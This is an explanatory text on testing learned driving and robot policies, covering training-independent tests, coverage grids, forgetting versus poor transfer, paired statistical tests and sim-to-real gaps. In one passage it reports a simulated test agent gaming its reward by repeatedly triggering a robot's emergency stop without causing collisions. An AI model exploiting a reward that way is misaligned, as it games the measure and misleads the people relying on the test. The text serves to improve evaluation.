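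Keeping test routes secret or having a separate team choose them does not make a test independent of the training data. A secret route may run through a town where the policy was trained, and a separate team may choose such a route without knowing about that training. Testers therefore need a record of the places, scenario classes and settings used in training. For example, Fail2Drive's new scenario classes are no longer new to a model trained on them.

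### A test that scores what training ignored

If neither the delivery vehicle's reward nor its test accounts for hard braking, the vehicle can pass even if it brakes hard enough to throw its goods around. New scenarios won't reveal this fault unless the testers also measure braking.

Small changes in scoring rules can greatly change a model's score. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares two sets of rules for Bench2Drive. One multiplies a route's score by 0.7 each time the model drives too slowly, so three instances reduce the score to about a third. The other reports speed separately and gives the same model a higher driving score.

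Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, changed the conditions and the pass mark for a controller called G-Maneuver. G-Maneuver performs a J-turn, in which a car reverses at speed, spins 180 degrees and drives off forwards. It follows a schedule of five phases (reversing, steering, counter-steering, accelerating and braking), with a fixed command for each and rules for when to switch to the next.

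G-Maneuver comes from earlier work by Azdam, Doma and Arab (2025), in *ManeuverGPT*. Language models proposed a schedule, tried it in CARLA and revised it after each run, without changing any network weights. They tried to minimise this cost:

L = α₁ × heading error + α₂ × collision + α₃ × jerk

Heading error is the difference between the car's final turn and 180 degrees. Collision is 1 if the car hits something and 0 otherwise, and jerk measures how abruptly its acceleration changes. The three α values are weights. The runs were on a dry road and started from the same initial state, and a run succeeded if the heading error was below 10 degrees. A sedan succeeded in 90.11% of runs and a sports coupé in 70.57%. The later study takes the result for the sedan, the easier car, as its starting point.

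Chandra Shekar and colleagues varied six dimensions:

| Dimension | Values |
|---|---|
| Weather, which sets the road's friction | Clear (0.9), cloudy (0.9), fog (0.85), rain (0.6) |
| Wait between placing the car and starting the turn | 0.5, 2.5, 4.5 or 6.5 seconds |
| Reversing speed at which the car starts to steer | 6, 10, 14 or 18 metres per second |
| Change of heading at which it starts to counter-steer | 75, 90 or 105 degrees |
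| Time of day | Day or night |
| Time the simulation runs on after the turn | 0, 5 or 10 seconds |

Together these values form a coverage grid, a list of every combination to test. Multiplying the number of values in each row gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 1,152 combinations, and Chandra Shekar and colleagues ran each one once. They included the last two dimensions to check the set-up, because neither should affect the turn, and found that neither did.

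To pass, the car had to turn 180 degrees, give or take 10, while the controller was active. It also had to be settled when the controller handed over to normal driving. Throughout the last half-second, it could rotate at no more than 20 degrees per second, and its direction of travel could differ from its heading by no more than 15 degrees. The training cost doesn't require the car to settle, so a car still spinning as it passes 180 degrees can score well.

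The car completed the turn in 215 trials (18.7%). In 20 of these it was still rotating or sliding at hand-over, which left 195 accepted trials (16.9%). The added requirement therefore accounts for only a small part of the fall from 90.11%.

The pass mark mattered much more when Chandra Shekar and colleagues compared their test with the score built into their simulation software. That score accepts any turn within 25 degrees of 180 and includes movement after hand-over. Of the 156 successes it counted, only 80 passed the stricter test. It also ranked the highest reversing speed with the largest heading threshold as the best setting, at 54.2%. With that setting, the controller never completed a turn and always failed the stricter test. It typically stopped at about 158 degrees, and the car coasted the rest of the way after hand-over.

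### What the 16.9% measures

Two of the six dimensions, the reversing speed and the heading at which the policy moves to the next phase, are the policy's own switching thresholds, so changing them changes the policy. The 16.9% is therefore an average over twelve versions of the schedule, many of which nobody would use, not the pass rate of the trained policy. Varying the thresholds still shows how badly a late or early switch affects the turn.

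The pass rate at the trained thresholds across all weathers and waiting times would be more useful, but Chandra Shekar and colleagues report neither that rate nor the trained values. Six of the twelve threshold pairs on the grid never passed, and the highest acceptance rate was 56.2%. The trained policy therefore passed at most 54 of its 96 trials if training chose one of these pairs, but its pass rate is unknown if training chose values between those on the grid.

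Even the 56.2% pass rate may understate the best pair's performance, because every trial with a half-second wait failed. Chandra Shekar and colleagues think the simulated car was still settling on its suspension after the program placed it on the road. A physical car doesn't start a manoeuvre that way. Without these trials, the best pair passed 54 out of 72, or 75%. That is still a substantial drop from 90.11%, but far smaller than the drop in the headline figures.

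The effect of weather is also unclear. The policy passed 22.6% of trials in rain, 20.1% in both clear and cloudy weather, and only 4.9% in fog, although rain makes the road much more slippery than fog. In the fog trials, the car was rolling at 0.49 metres per second when the turn began, so either the fog setting or the rolling start could explain the low pass rate.

### Coverage grids

Testing a grid of parameter values reveals combinations that varying one parameter at a time would miss. At a reversing speed of 10 metres per second, the policy passed some of the time with every heading threshold. At 6 metres per second, it passed only with the threshold of 75 degrees. A tester who tried 6 metres per second only with a threshold of 90 degrees would have concluded that the speed was unusable.

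The drawback of testing the full grid is its size, since adding one more dimension with four values would raise the number of trials from 1,152 to 4,608. Chandra Shekar and colleagues tried a search that tests only part of the grid. It begins with the extreme values of each dimension, in every weather. Where two trials along the same line give different results, it tests points between them until it finds where the result changes. It then samples the middle of the grid and tests the neighbours of every accepted trial. The search used 631 trials, or 54.8% of the grid, and found 181 of the 195 accepted trials. It missed small groups of successes at high speeds because none of its samples landed on one.

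One common kind of coverage measure counts how many values of each dimension the testers have tried. The search reached 100% on this measure while missing 14 accepted trials. Four well-chosen trials would be enough to reach 100%, because no dimension has more than four values. Chandra Shekar and colleagues also calculated that the search had found 92.8% of the accepted trials next to a failure. That figure is more informative, but they could calculate it only because they had already run the whole grid.

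The number of trials can also be much higher than the number of meaningfully different conditions. Time of day and the time after the turn made almost no difference, so the 1,152 trials amount to about 192 different conditions, each run six times.

### Two turns in a physical car

Chandra Shekar and colleagues used the simulated results to choose a relatively safe setting for a physical test, with a reversing speed of about 6 metres per second. A modified Mini Cooper then performed two J-turns in an open parking lot, turning 179.3 and 170.7 degrees, both within the 10-degree limit. This shows that the manoeuvre is possible on a physical car, but two successes are weak evidence of reliability, because a controller that fails half the time would succeed twice in a row one time in four.

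In accepted simulated trials, the peak sideways acceleration averaged 17.0 metres per second squared, compared with 1.6 and 4.9 in the physical car. The simulated car was faster, which explains part of the difference. But it leaned only about a tenth as far as the physical car, and a car that corners harder should lean more. Chandra Shekar and colleagues suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff.

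They report a close match in sideslip, the angle between where the car points and where it is going. It peaked at 87.6 degrees in the physical car and about 85 in simulation. This adds little to the match in heading, because they calculated the physical car's sideslip from its change in heading instead of measuring it directly. The calculation assumes that the car kept moving in nearly the same direction, and under that assumption any car that turns through 180 degrees passes through a sideslip of about 90.

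### Distant tests and expected use

A test that differs more from training is a better measure of how well the policy generalizes, but it may be less like the conditions the policy will meet in service. Bench2Drive, for example, tests models in towns where they have trained. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) calls it more of a training benchmark than a test of unseen towns, but also likens it to geofenced Level 4 driving, in which a car drives itself without human help but only within a fixed area.

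If a delivery vehicle will only ever work in one yard, remembering that yard's roads is a legitimate skill. A test there gives the best estimate of its success rate, and a test in a distant yard may underestimate that rate. If the company plans to sell the vehicle to other sites, the distant yard is the fairer test. The vehicle's operational design domain should determine which results count towards a safety claim.

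Memorizing an area can cause a planner to make errors even if it only operates there. Poh and colleagues show a scene in which planners trained at a place reproduced its stored map even where the cameras showed something different. Such a planner might follow the old layout after roadworks. Testers can check for this with places that have changed since the policy trained on them, which are both realistic and new to the policy.

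A grid creates a similar conflict, because it gives every combination equal weight. In the J-turn study, a quarter of the trials were in fog. If a car met fog in 2% of its driving, rain in 10% and dry weather in the rest, the same results would give a pass rate of about 20% instead of 16.9%. Equal weights are useful for finding where a policy fails, but to estimate how often it will fail in service, testers have to weight each condition by its expected frequency.

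## A test design that tells forgetting from poor transfer

Developers can't tell from a low score on unseen scenarios whether a policy lost an ability or never had it. Suppose the delivery vehicle trains among forklifts and then succeeds in 62% of episodes in a yard with a wet floor, which it has never trained on. If it succeeded there in 90% of episodes before the forklift training, it has forgotten something. If it managed only 62% before, its skill on dry floors never fully transferred to wet ones. The remedies differ because replaying old data may prevent forgetting but can't teach the vehicle about floors missing from that data. Developers have to test several checkpoints on several groups of scenarios to distinguish the two faults.

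### The test matrix

Developers start with two checkpoints, one from just before the update and one from just after it. They test both on four groups of scenarios:

1. Earlier scenarios, which the policy trained on before the update, with fresh random seeds so that it can't pass by remembering particular episodes.
2. Current scenarios, which the policy trained on during the update, also with fresh seeds. A policy that learned nothing from the update may have forgotten nothing either, and this group exposes that.
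3. Unseen scenarios in the same simulator, free of leakage from training. These should include altered versions of earlier scenarios as well as new classes.
4. Earlier scenarios rebuilt in a second simulator with different physics and sensors. If a loss appears in both simulators, a quirk of one of them is unlikely to explain it.

They should rerun the old checkpoint instead of relying on its recorded scores, because the simulator may have changed since. They also train a reference policy on the earlier and current scenarios together, with the same network and the same total amount of training, and test it on all four groups. Here is a constructed example for the delivery vehicle, with success rates from 300 episodes per cell:

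| Scenarios | Old checkpoint | New checkpoint | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier yards | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Forklift yards (current) | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Earlier yards with a wet floor (unseen) | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Yards with a closed gate (unseen) | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Earlier yards in a second simulator | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.90 |

The vehicle learned to work among forklifts but forgot part of its earlier skill, and its success in the earlier yards fell by 16 points, with a margin of error of about 5. The reference policy does well in both kinds of yard, so the network can hold both skills, and the loss came from training on them in sequence. The equal average of the two trained groups rises from 0.685 to 0.88, so reporting only that average would have hidden the loss. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends reporting retention of old tasks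 and learning of new ones separately.

On wet floors the vehicle lost 28 points, and the generalization gap between dry and wet floors grew from 7 points to 19. Neither checkpoint could deal with the closed gate, so the new checkpoint's 0.14 there reflects poor transfer rather than forgetting. The reference policy does no better, which suggests that the vehicle needs training with gates and that reordering its existing training would not help.

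Both checkpoints score 6 or 7 points lower in the second simulator than in the first, so some of the vehicle's skill depends on details of the first simulator. But the drop from the old checkpoint to the new one is almost the same in both simulators, so it is hard to attribute the forgetting to either one. A full matrix would also include a safety measure in every cell, because success can hold steady while safety gets worse.

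### From pattern to diagnosis

In the table below, "pass" means reaching a success rate that the developers set in advance. One update can produce several of these patterns at once.

| Pattern | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|
| The old checkpoint passes earlier scenarios and the new one fails them | Forgetting |
| Both checkpoints pass earlier scenarios and fail unseen ones | Poor transfer |
| Both pass earlier scenarios, but only the old one passes unseen ones | Forgetting that shows only on held-out scenarios |
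| Both fail earlier scenarios, and the reference policy passes them | The policy never learned them in sequence, or forgot them before this update; a checkpoint from the end of that stage will show which |
| Both checkpoints and the reference policy fail earlier scenarios | An unsuitable reward, too little training, too small a network or an impossible scenario |
| The new checkpoint fails current scenarios, but a newly initialized network learns them | Loss of plasticity |
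| Both pass in the first simulator and fail in the second | Reliance on details of the first simulator, or a mistake in rebuilding the scenarios |
| The old checkpoint fails scenarios that it used to pass | A change in the simulator or the test |

*Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) reports a clear case of forgetting in a robot policy. After further training on expert demonstrations of new tasks, the policy succeeded at those tasks in 93% of simulated episodes, but its success rate on ten earlier tasks fell from 90.8% to 16.6%, with six of the ten falling to zero.

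Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found both forgetting and poor transfer in their experiments for *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*. They took a policy trained on 117 simulated tasks and trained it further on one new task, using about 45 demonstrations. They then tested it on the new task as demonstrated, on the new task with altered positions, backgrounds and clutter, and on 20 of the old tasks. Success on the old tasks fell as training went on, which is forgetting. Success on the altered versions of the new task stayed well below success on the demonstrated version, which is poor transfer.

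Averaging the policy's weights from before and after the further training helped with both forgetting and poor transfer. The researchers chose the proportions using one altered scene, which they kept out of the final test. On a physical robot, the policy with ordinary further training succeeded at new tasks 70% to 80% of the time when the scene matched the demonstrations, but only 30% to 50% of the time in altered scenes. In altered scenes, the averaged policy succeeded more than 60% of the time on one task and nearly 80% on the other. It also did as well on old tasks as the original policy.

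A jointly trained policy can be a poor reference, although interleaved training provided a good one in Nolle and colleagues' parking study. In *Dream to Remember*, Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues (2026) kept a pretrained robot policy fixed and trained a small module to steer it through eight new tasks. A module trained on all eight together succeeded in 54.6% of episodes, despite being given more training. One that learned them in turn while rehearsing earlier tasks reached 74.9%, and eight separate modules, one per task, averaged 91.3%. Tharwat and colleagues attribute the jointly trained module's lower score to the difficulty of learning eight tasks at once from rewards that come only with success. A developer who saw only the 54.6% might wrongly conclude that the module was too small.

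A policy that scores slightly below the reference hasn't necessarily forgotten anything. In Hu and colleagues' experiments with large robot policies, joint training beat sequential training by about 5 points on some benchmarks. Doubling the training on the weakest task in each of those benchmarks closed the gap.

### Forgetting that only unseen scenarios reveal

A policy can pass a retention test on earlier scenarios while losing its ability to handle small variations of them. Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues found this in Pi0, a large pretrained robot policy (*Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, 2026). They trained it on four sets of ten tasks, one task after another within each set, and replayed 1,000 stored frames from every earlier task. After each task they tested it on the original scenes and on altered ones, in which the camera, lighting, background, layout, wording of the instruction,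 sensor noise or starting position of the robot had changed.

There was almost no forgetting on the original scenes, where the average change after later training ranged across sets from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 3.6. On the altered scenes, the average loss was between 16 and 48 points, and success often dropped to about zero after one or two more tasks. The loss was smallest on the hardest set, where the policy probably had little success on altered scenes initially.

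Poor transfer explains part of the low scores, because the policy already did worse on altered scenes right after learning a task. The further decline is forgetting, since the policy had succeeded in those scenes and later failed in them. The stored frames all came from the original scenes, so replay did not train the policy to keep working in any others.

Ruiz and colleagues also fitted linear formulas to estimate the position of the gripper or an object from the network's internal signals. Formulas fitted on the original scenes worked badly on altered ones, but formulas fitted on altered scenes recovered much of the information. The network may therefore still encode these positions, but in a form that the rest of the policy can no longer use. This evidence is correlational, and all the results come from a single training run of one model.

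Hu and colleagues found the opposite with three training runs per method. With the on-policy method that had caused almost no forgetting, success on held-out tasks rose by 3.3 to 5.8 points on their three main benchmarks. When they switched to imitation on one of these benchmarks, held-out success fell from 51.5% to 1.1%. Ruiz and colleagues' policy also learned by imitation, which may be why it lost so much. But Hu and colleagues held out entirely different tasks, while Ruiz and colleagues held out altered versions of trained tasks. Running Hu and colleagues' checkpoints on the altered scenes would show whether the on-policy method also protects against the loss Ruiz and colleagues found.

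### What a clean run of episodes proves

If a policy fails with probability p in each episode, it gets through n independent episodes without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 episodes with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.99%. A policy that fails 1% of the time would get through 300 episodes without a failure about 5% of the time. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes with no failures. One failure in 300 episodes raises the bound to about 1.6%. If a tester reruns the failed episode until it passes, the bound is no longer valid.

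The formula assumes independent episodes. If a tester runs 100 seeds three times each and the outcome depends only on the seed, the test has only 100 independent observations, and the bound is 3%. When repeats agree only partly, a common correction divides the number of episodes by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats per seed and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 3 and ρ = 0.5, 300 episodes count as 150 independent ones, and the bound is 2%.

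The same problem affects comparisons between policies. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), a study of robot policies with three repeats per seed, warns that treating the repeats as independent may give p-values that are too small. It instead uses a cluster bootstrap, which draws seeds at random with replacement, keeps each seed's repeats together, and recalculates the difference 20,000 times to see how much it varies.

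### Comparing two checkpoints on the same episodes

Testing both checkpoints on the same seeds removes much of the luck of the draw. Suppose developers run the old and new checkpoints on 1,000 earlier-scenario episodes with different seeds. The old one fails 20 times and the new one 30 times:

| | New checkpoint passes | New checkpoint fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old checkpoint passes | 966 | 14 |
| Old checkpoint fails | 4 | 16 |

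The update caused 14 new failures and repaired 4 old ones. McNemar's test ignores the 982 episodes in which the checkpoints agree. If the update hadn't changed the overall failure rate, each of the 18 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With b new failures and c repairs, the exact p-value is:

p = 2 × Σ C(b+c, i) × (1/2)^(b+c), for i = 0 to min(b, c)

Here C(b+c, i) is the number of ways to choose i episodes out of the b + c disagreements. The sum is 4,048/262,144, or about 0.015, and doubling it to allow for a change in either direction gives 0.03. That is fairly good evidence that the new checkpoint is worse. If the developers had compared the 20 failures with the 30 as if the samples were unpaired, the p-value would have been about 0.15, and they might have dismissed the difference as chance.

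Researchers now use this test widely for robot policies. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) uses the exact formula when fewer than 25 pairs disagree and an approximation otherwise. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) compares versions of a robot system on 100 episodes with identical seeds and starting states. *NeutronGym* (2026), which tests AI agents on designing scientific instruments, reports the number of disagreeing pairs with the p-value so readers can see how few episodes a difference may rest on.

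The four counts are also useful on their own. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) sorts 8,000 pairs of episodes per policy this way, where each pair compares an episode with and without a sudden change in the robot's surroundings. SmolVLA had the smallest overall drop of any policy, at 11.0 points. But it succeeded in only 26.1% of episodes without the change, and the change made it fail in more than half of the episodes where it had succeeded.

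Identical seeds don't always produce identical conditions. Other road users may react differently to each policy, and even repeated runs of one policy can differ, as in Bulat and colleagues' CARLA test. Developers can measure this run-to-run variation by running the old checkpoint twice on the same seeds and counting how often the outcomes differ. Such noise adds new failures and repairs in roughly equal numbers, so McNemar's test still works for the overall rate, but the update may not have caused all 14 new failures.

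### Showing that nothing got much worse

A test that finds no significant drop may have been too small to detect one. Suppose developers run 100 pairs, and the old checkpoint fails twice and the new one 5 times, with 4 new failures and 1 repair. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.375. The best estimate is still a loss of 3 points, and a rough 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 7. The developers could report "no significant forgetting" on this evidence even if the controller had lost 7 points of reliability, and a smaller test would make that report easier to obtain.

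A non-inferiority test removes this perverse incentive. Before testing, the developers set a margin, which is the largest loss they would accept. They approve the update only if the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below the margin, so a small test with a wide interval fails.

In the example with 1,000 pairs, the estimated loss is 1 point, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 1.8. The update passes with a margin of 2 points and fails with a margin of 1. The new checkpoint is significantly worse than the old one by McNemar's test, which checks for a loss of any size, but the loss is still acceptable under the 2-point margin. If the two checkpoints were equally good and disagreed as often as in the example, the developers would need about 1,400 pairs for an 80% chance of passing with the 1-point margin.

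The margin should depend on how harmful the loss would be. A drop of 1 percentage point in on-time deliveries may be tolerable, but if the old policy collided in 0.1% of episodes, the same margin would allow eleven times as many collisions. Coursey and colleagues' conditions for a safe update include a margin for reward, ε, and a separate limit on cost.

Whatever margin developers choose, they accept all losses below it. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) describes a robot system that reverts to an earlier version of a skill when performance drops by more than 15%. When the researchers deliberately damaged the skills, smaller losses never triggered a reversion, as intended. The system compares each result with the median of the previous three, so a series of small losses could also add up unnoticed. For example, ten updates that each lose 1 point can all pass a test against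 the previous version. Developers can prevent this by also comparing every new checkpoint with one fixed version, such as the first one deployed.

Developers often want to stop testing as soon as the answer seems clear. With an ordinary significance test, checking after every batch and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 raises the false alarm rate far above 5%. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) presents a sequential test for comparing robot policies that lets the tester stop early and still keep the confidence level chosen in advance. The test separated policies faster when it used scores for partial progress on a task instead of only success or failure.

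### Many scenarios and several training runs

If developers test 20 scenario classes separately at the 5% level and nothing has changed, they have up to a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. *When One Step Is Enough* uses the Holm correction to limit this risk. The correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *NeutronGym* contains more than a dozen tests and treats a result as confirmed only if its p-value is below 0.001.

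Such corrections can make a safety test miss real losses. With 20 classes, a real loss with a p-value of 0.03 would not be significant after the Holm correction. A missed loss usually does more harm than a false alarm, so it makes sense to treat each alarm from the uncorrected tests as a reason to run more episodes of that class with new seeds. If the developers instead require the update to pass a non-inferiority test in every class, they don't need a correction against wrongly approving it, because failing in one class is enough to block the release. However, each class must have enough episodes, or a good update will probably fail in at least one of them by chance.

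Running more episodes makes the score for one checkpoint more precise, but it doesn't help predict how another training run would turn out. Suppose a developer trains a policy five times with the same method but different random seeds, and the success rates on earlier scenarios are 0.72, 0.81, 0.88, 0.93 and 0.96. With 1,000 episodes per checkpoint, each score is accurate to within about 3 percentage points. The average for the method is 0.86, with a 95% interval from about 0.74 to 0.98. Even a million episodes per checkpoint would hardly narrow that interval.

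Developers need several training runs to claim that a training method prevents forgetting, or that next month's update will be as safe as this one. If they only want to release one particular checkpoint, they need many episodes with that checkpoint instead.

### Regression testing after every update

Software engineers rerun old tests after each change to a program, which is called regression testing. They can often skip tests of code that the change doesn't affect. Testers of a neural-network policy can't skip tests this way, because a change in shared weights may alter the policy's behaviour in any scenario.

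Rerunning every test is expensive, especially when some use physical vehicles. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) argues that developers who retrain a driving system must reconsider earlier evidence for every claim the update affects. It calls for experiments that compare targeted with full retesting and count both the physical tests saved and the important changes missed. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026) also addresses which tests to rerun, for machines that receive new software remotely.

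Until such experiments give clearer guidance, a reasonable compromise is to keep two sets of tests. Developers run a fixed set of past failures and important scenarios after every update to get a quick warning. Because this set also influences which checkpoints they keep, its pass rate becomes too optimistic, so before a release they run the full matrix with fresh seeds to estimate how much has changed.

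### Searching for rare failures

Random episodes are a poor way to find rare failures. In *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022) used reinforcement learning to train a simulated car to brake for an obstacle 100 metres ahead, on a road with a patch of varying friction. After 15,000 training episodes, they needed an average of 22,252 random episodes to find each failure. At that rate, 300 random episodes would include no failures nearly 99% of the time, and 15,000 would include none about half the time.

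They then tried directed search, which concentrates on conditions where failure seems likely. One method trained a second network on the later part of the training record to predict which starting conditions lead to a crash. It drew many conditions, simulated only the one with the highest predicted risk, and found a failure every 36 episodes on average. Another method fitted a probability distribution to past failures, drew new conditions from it, and needed only 4 episodes per failure.

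The second method did much worse on a simpler road without the patch, where it needed an average of 3,991 episodes. Vardhan and Sztipanovits attribute this to failures during training that were unlike those of the finished policy. The same thing can happen after an update if the old policy's failures guide the search but the updated policy fails in different scenarios.

Starting a new search for failures with each version is slow. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, tested ways to reuse earlier searches on successive versions of a simulated car and of a player in a grid world. In each search, an opponent, such as a pedestrian, learned to cause collisions. Retraining only the last layer of the previous opponent's network started well but usually ended up worse than a new search. Another method trained a new opponent from scratch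 and also learned when to rely on each earlier one. It found failures more effectively than a new search and sometimes needed less than a tenth of the training.

A test can produce many failures of only a few kinds. Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, trained a simulated worker to provoke collisions with a factory robot whose controller was not learned. The trained worker caused more collisions than random movement in 24 of 27 comparisons. But it found more of the eight or nine possible types of collision than random movement did in only four of nine set-ups, and fewer in one.

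When its reward built up over time, the worker also learned to exploit it by repeatedly stepping in front of the robot, triggering an emergency stop and stepping back, without causing a collision. Huck and colleagues solved this by rewarding only the riskiest moment of each episode.

Directed search can uncover individual cases of forgetting. If the new checkpoint crashes in a situation the search finds, and the old one handles it reliably, the policy has lost that ability. But the number of such cases doesn't show that the policy got worse overall. If two equally good checkpoints fail in different situations, a search for failures in either one will find situations that the other mostly handles. A fair comparison searches for failures in both checkpoints with the same effort.

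Nor does the share of failures in a directed search say how often the policy will fail in service. Vardhan and Sztipanovits' best method failed the braking controller in about one episode in four, thousands of times the rate in random episodes. Converting one rate into the other means weighting conditions by their expected frequency, as with a coverage grid, and also correcting for how often the search produced them:

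estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ fail(x_i) × p(x_i)/q(x_i)

Here n is the number of episodes, fail(x_i) is 1 if episode i fails and 0 otherwise, and p and q are the probabilities of the conditions x_i in normal operation and in the search. Suppose half of a search's 1,000 episodes take place on a kind of icy patch that occurs in one in 10,000 episodes of normal operation, and that 100 of these fail and no others do. The raw failure rate is 10%. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, so the estimated rate in normal operation is 0.002%.

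The calculation works only if the search can reach every condition that causes failures and the developers know q. They know q when they draw conditions from a fixed distribution, but rarely when an opponent keeps changing its behaviour as it learns. They also need p, which a simulator's random episodes don't automatically provide. In the braking experiment, the researchers drew the car's speed from a bell curve they had chosen, centred on 35 miles per hour, so even the rate of one failure in 22,252 episodes applies only to their simulated road.

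## How far simulation can stand in for real operation

The success rates in the delivery vehicle's test matrix all come from simulation. A simulated pass is evidence about the physical vehicle only if the policy would act similarly in the matching real yard and get a similar result. A simulated success rate applies to real operation only if the tested situations also occur about as often as they do in service. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's behaviour in simulation and in the physical world. It can come from how the simulator models physics, sensors, and other people and vehicles, or from the choice of scenarios.

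### Where simulations go wrong

Errors in the physics change what happens after the policy acts. In the J-turn study, the simulated car turned like the physical one, but its sideways acceleration and roll didn't match. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes a way to measure such errors without running the policy. Engineers record the actions in a real run, replay them in the simulator, and compare the simulated and real states over the run. Because the policy isn't running, faults in the simulated camera images can't affect the result. But nothing steers the simulated machine back on course either, so small errors build up, and the replay may exaggerate an error that a running policy would correct.

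Sensor errors change what the policy takes in and can greatly affect its performance, as with the robot arm whose success rate halved when a red cube turned blue. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, compared a physical robot arm with a simulated copy. To make the images match, they copied the texture of the real table, scanned the room for the background and lined up the cameras. They also adjusted the simulated lighting until the policy did as well as possible, which favours the policy, since real lighting may suit it less well. Testers can look for sensor errors by giving a policy a real image and its simulated counterpart and comparing the resulting actions.

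Simulated people and vehicles may not react as real ones would. Some simulators, such as NAVSIMv1, replay recorded traffic. If the tested car brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, the car behind may hit it, although a real driver would have slowed down. Simulated drivers that do react can cause the opposite error if they always give way, because a policy that pushes into every gap will then seem safe.

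Even a perfectly accurate simulator gives the wrong success rate if its mix of scenarios differs from that in real operation. Developers can reweight the results to correct this if they know how often each condition occurs in real operation, but reweighting can't account for conditions they didn't test.

Errors in a simulator can also cancel out. The simulated floor might be too slippery while the simulated workers keep too far out of the way, leaving the overall success rate about right. If an update makes the vehicle drive faster, the floor matters more and the two errors no longer balance. The simulator may then misestimate the new checkpoint's success rate even though its estimate for the old one was good.

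### When a second simulator helps

The second simulator in the test matrix guards against quirks of the first, but only to the extent that the two make different errors. Suppose each wrongly passes the delivery vehicle in 10% of the situations that would be dangerous in reality. If their mistakes are independent, both wrongly pass it in 1% of those situations. If both make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 10% and the second simulator has added nothing. In general, for an error rate p and a correlation ρ between the mistakes, the chance that both are wrong is:

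p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 10% and ρ = 0.5, this is 5.5%, much closer to the result for one simulator than for two independent ones.

Two simulators with different names can share a physics engine, 3D models, traffic recordings or a developer's estimate of floor friction. They almost always share the developers' list of scenarios. Testers should therefore list what the two have in common before counting the second as separate evidence.

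Disagreement between simulators is often more informative than agreement because it shows which results depend on how the engineers modelled the world, and so where a real trial would be most useful.

### Ranking, success rate and individual trials

Developers can check a simulator by testing the same policies in it and on physical machines. The two sets of results may match in how the policies rank, in how often each one succeeds, or in the outcome of each trial.

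An early measure of agreement came from *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), which proposed the sim-to-real correlation coefficient. This is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the policies' scores in simulation, x_i, and in reality, y_i:

r = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √[Σ(x_i − x̄)² Σ(y_i − ȳ)²]

Here x̄ and ȳ are the average scores. A value near 1 means that real scores rise with simulated scores in a nearly straight line, while a value near 0 means that developers can't use the simulator to choose between policies. The paper also suggests adjusting the simulator's settings to raise the coefficient. Developers who do this need to measure the final coefficient on other policies or trials, for the same reason that a chosen checkpoint needs a separate test.

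How closely a simulation matches the physical set-up can matter more than the size of a benchmark. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared networks that process camera images for robots. Networks that scored higher on CortexBench, a general simulated benchmark, tended to do worse on physical robots (correlation −0.475). When the researchers simulated the same tasks and conditions as in the physical tests, the correlation was 0.895.

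Developers can choose the best of several policies if simulation ranks them correctly. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared simulated scores for picking up objects with results from 752 physical trials. The Spearman correlation, which uses only the policies' ranks, was 0.98, and the Pearson correlation was 0.96. The correlations for opening and closing things were also positive but less certain, because there were fewer physical trials.

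A simulator that swaps two policies with real success rates of 70% and 68% does little harm, but one that swaps policies at 90% and 70% could lead a developer to release a much worse policy. *SimFoundry* (2026) accounts for the size of these differences with a measure called mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, testers find the largest real score difference between it and any policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it. They then average these differences over all policies. With three policies at 90%, 70% and 68%, swapping the lower two gives (0 + 2 + 2)/3, or 1.3 points, while swapping the upper two gives (20 + 20 + 0)/3, or 13.3 points.

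A simulator can rank policies perfectly and still give the wrong success rates. If three policies succeed in 40%, 60% and 80% of real trials but 20%, 30% and 40% of simulated ones, the Pearson and rank correlations are both 1. To show that the rates agree, testers have to plot simulated scores against real ones and check that the points lie close to the line where the two are equal. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports that the points for four robot policies, tested on three tasks at several levels of difficulty, clustered tightly around that line, with a Pearson correlation of 0.91.

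A simulator can agree closely with real results across very different policies and still miss forgetting. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that the Pearson correlation is unstable when policies have similar real success rates. Successive checkpoints often do. If the policies' real success rates range from 10% to 90%, a simulator that is off by 5 points will still correlate strongly with reality, but the same error could hide a 3-point loss after an update.

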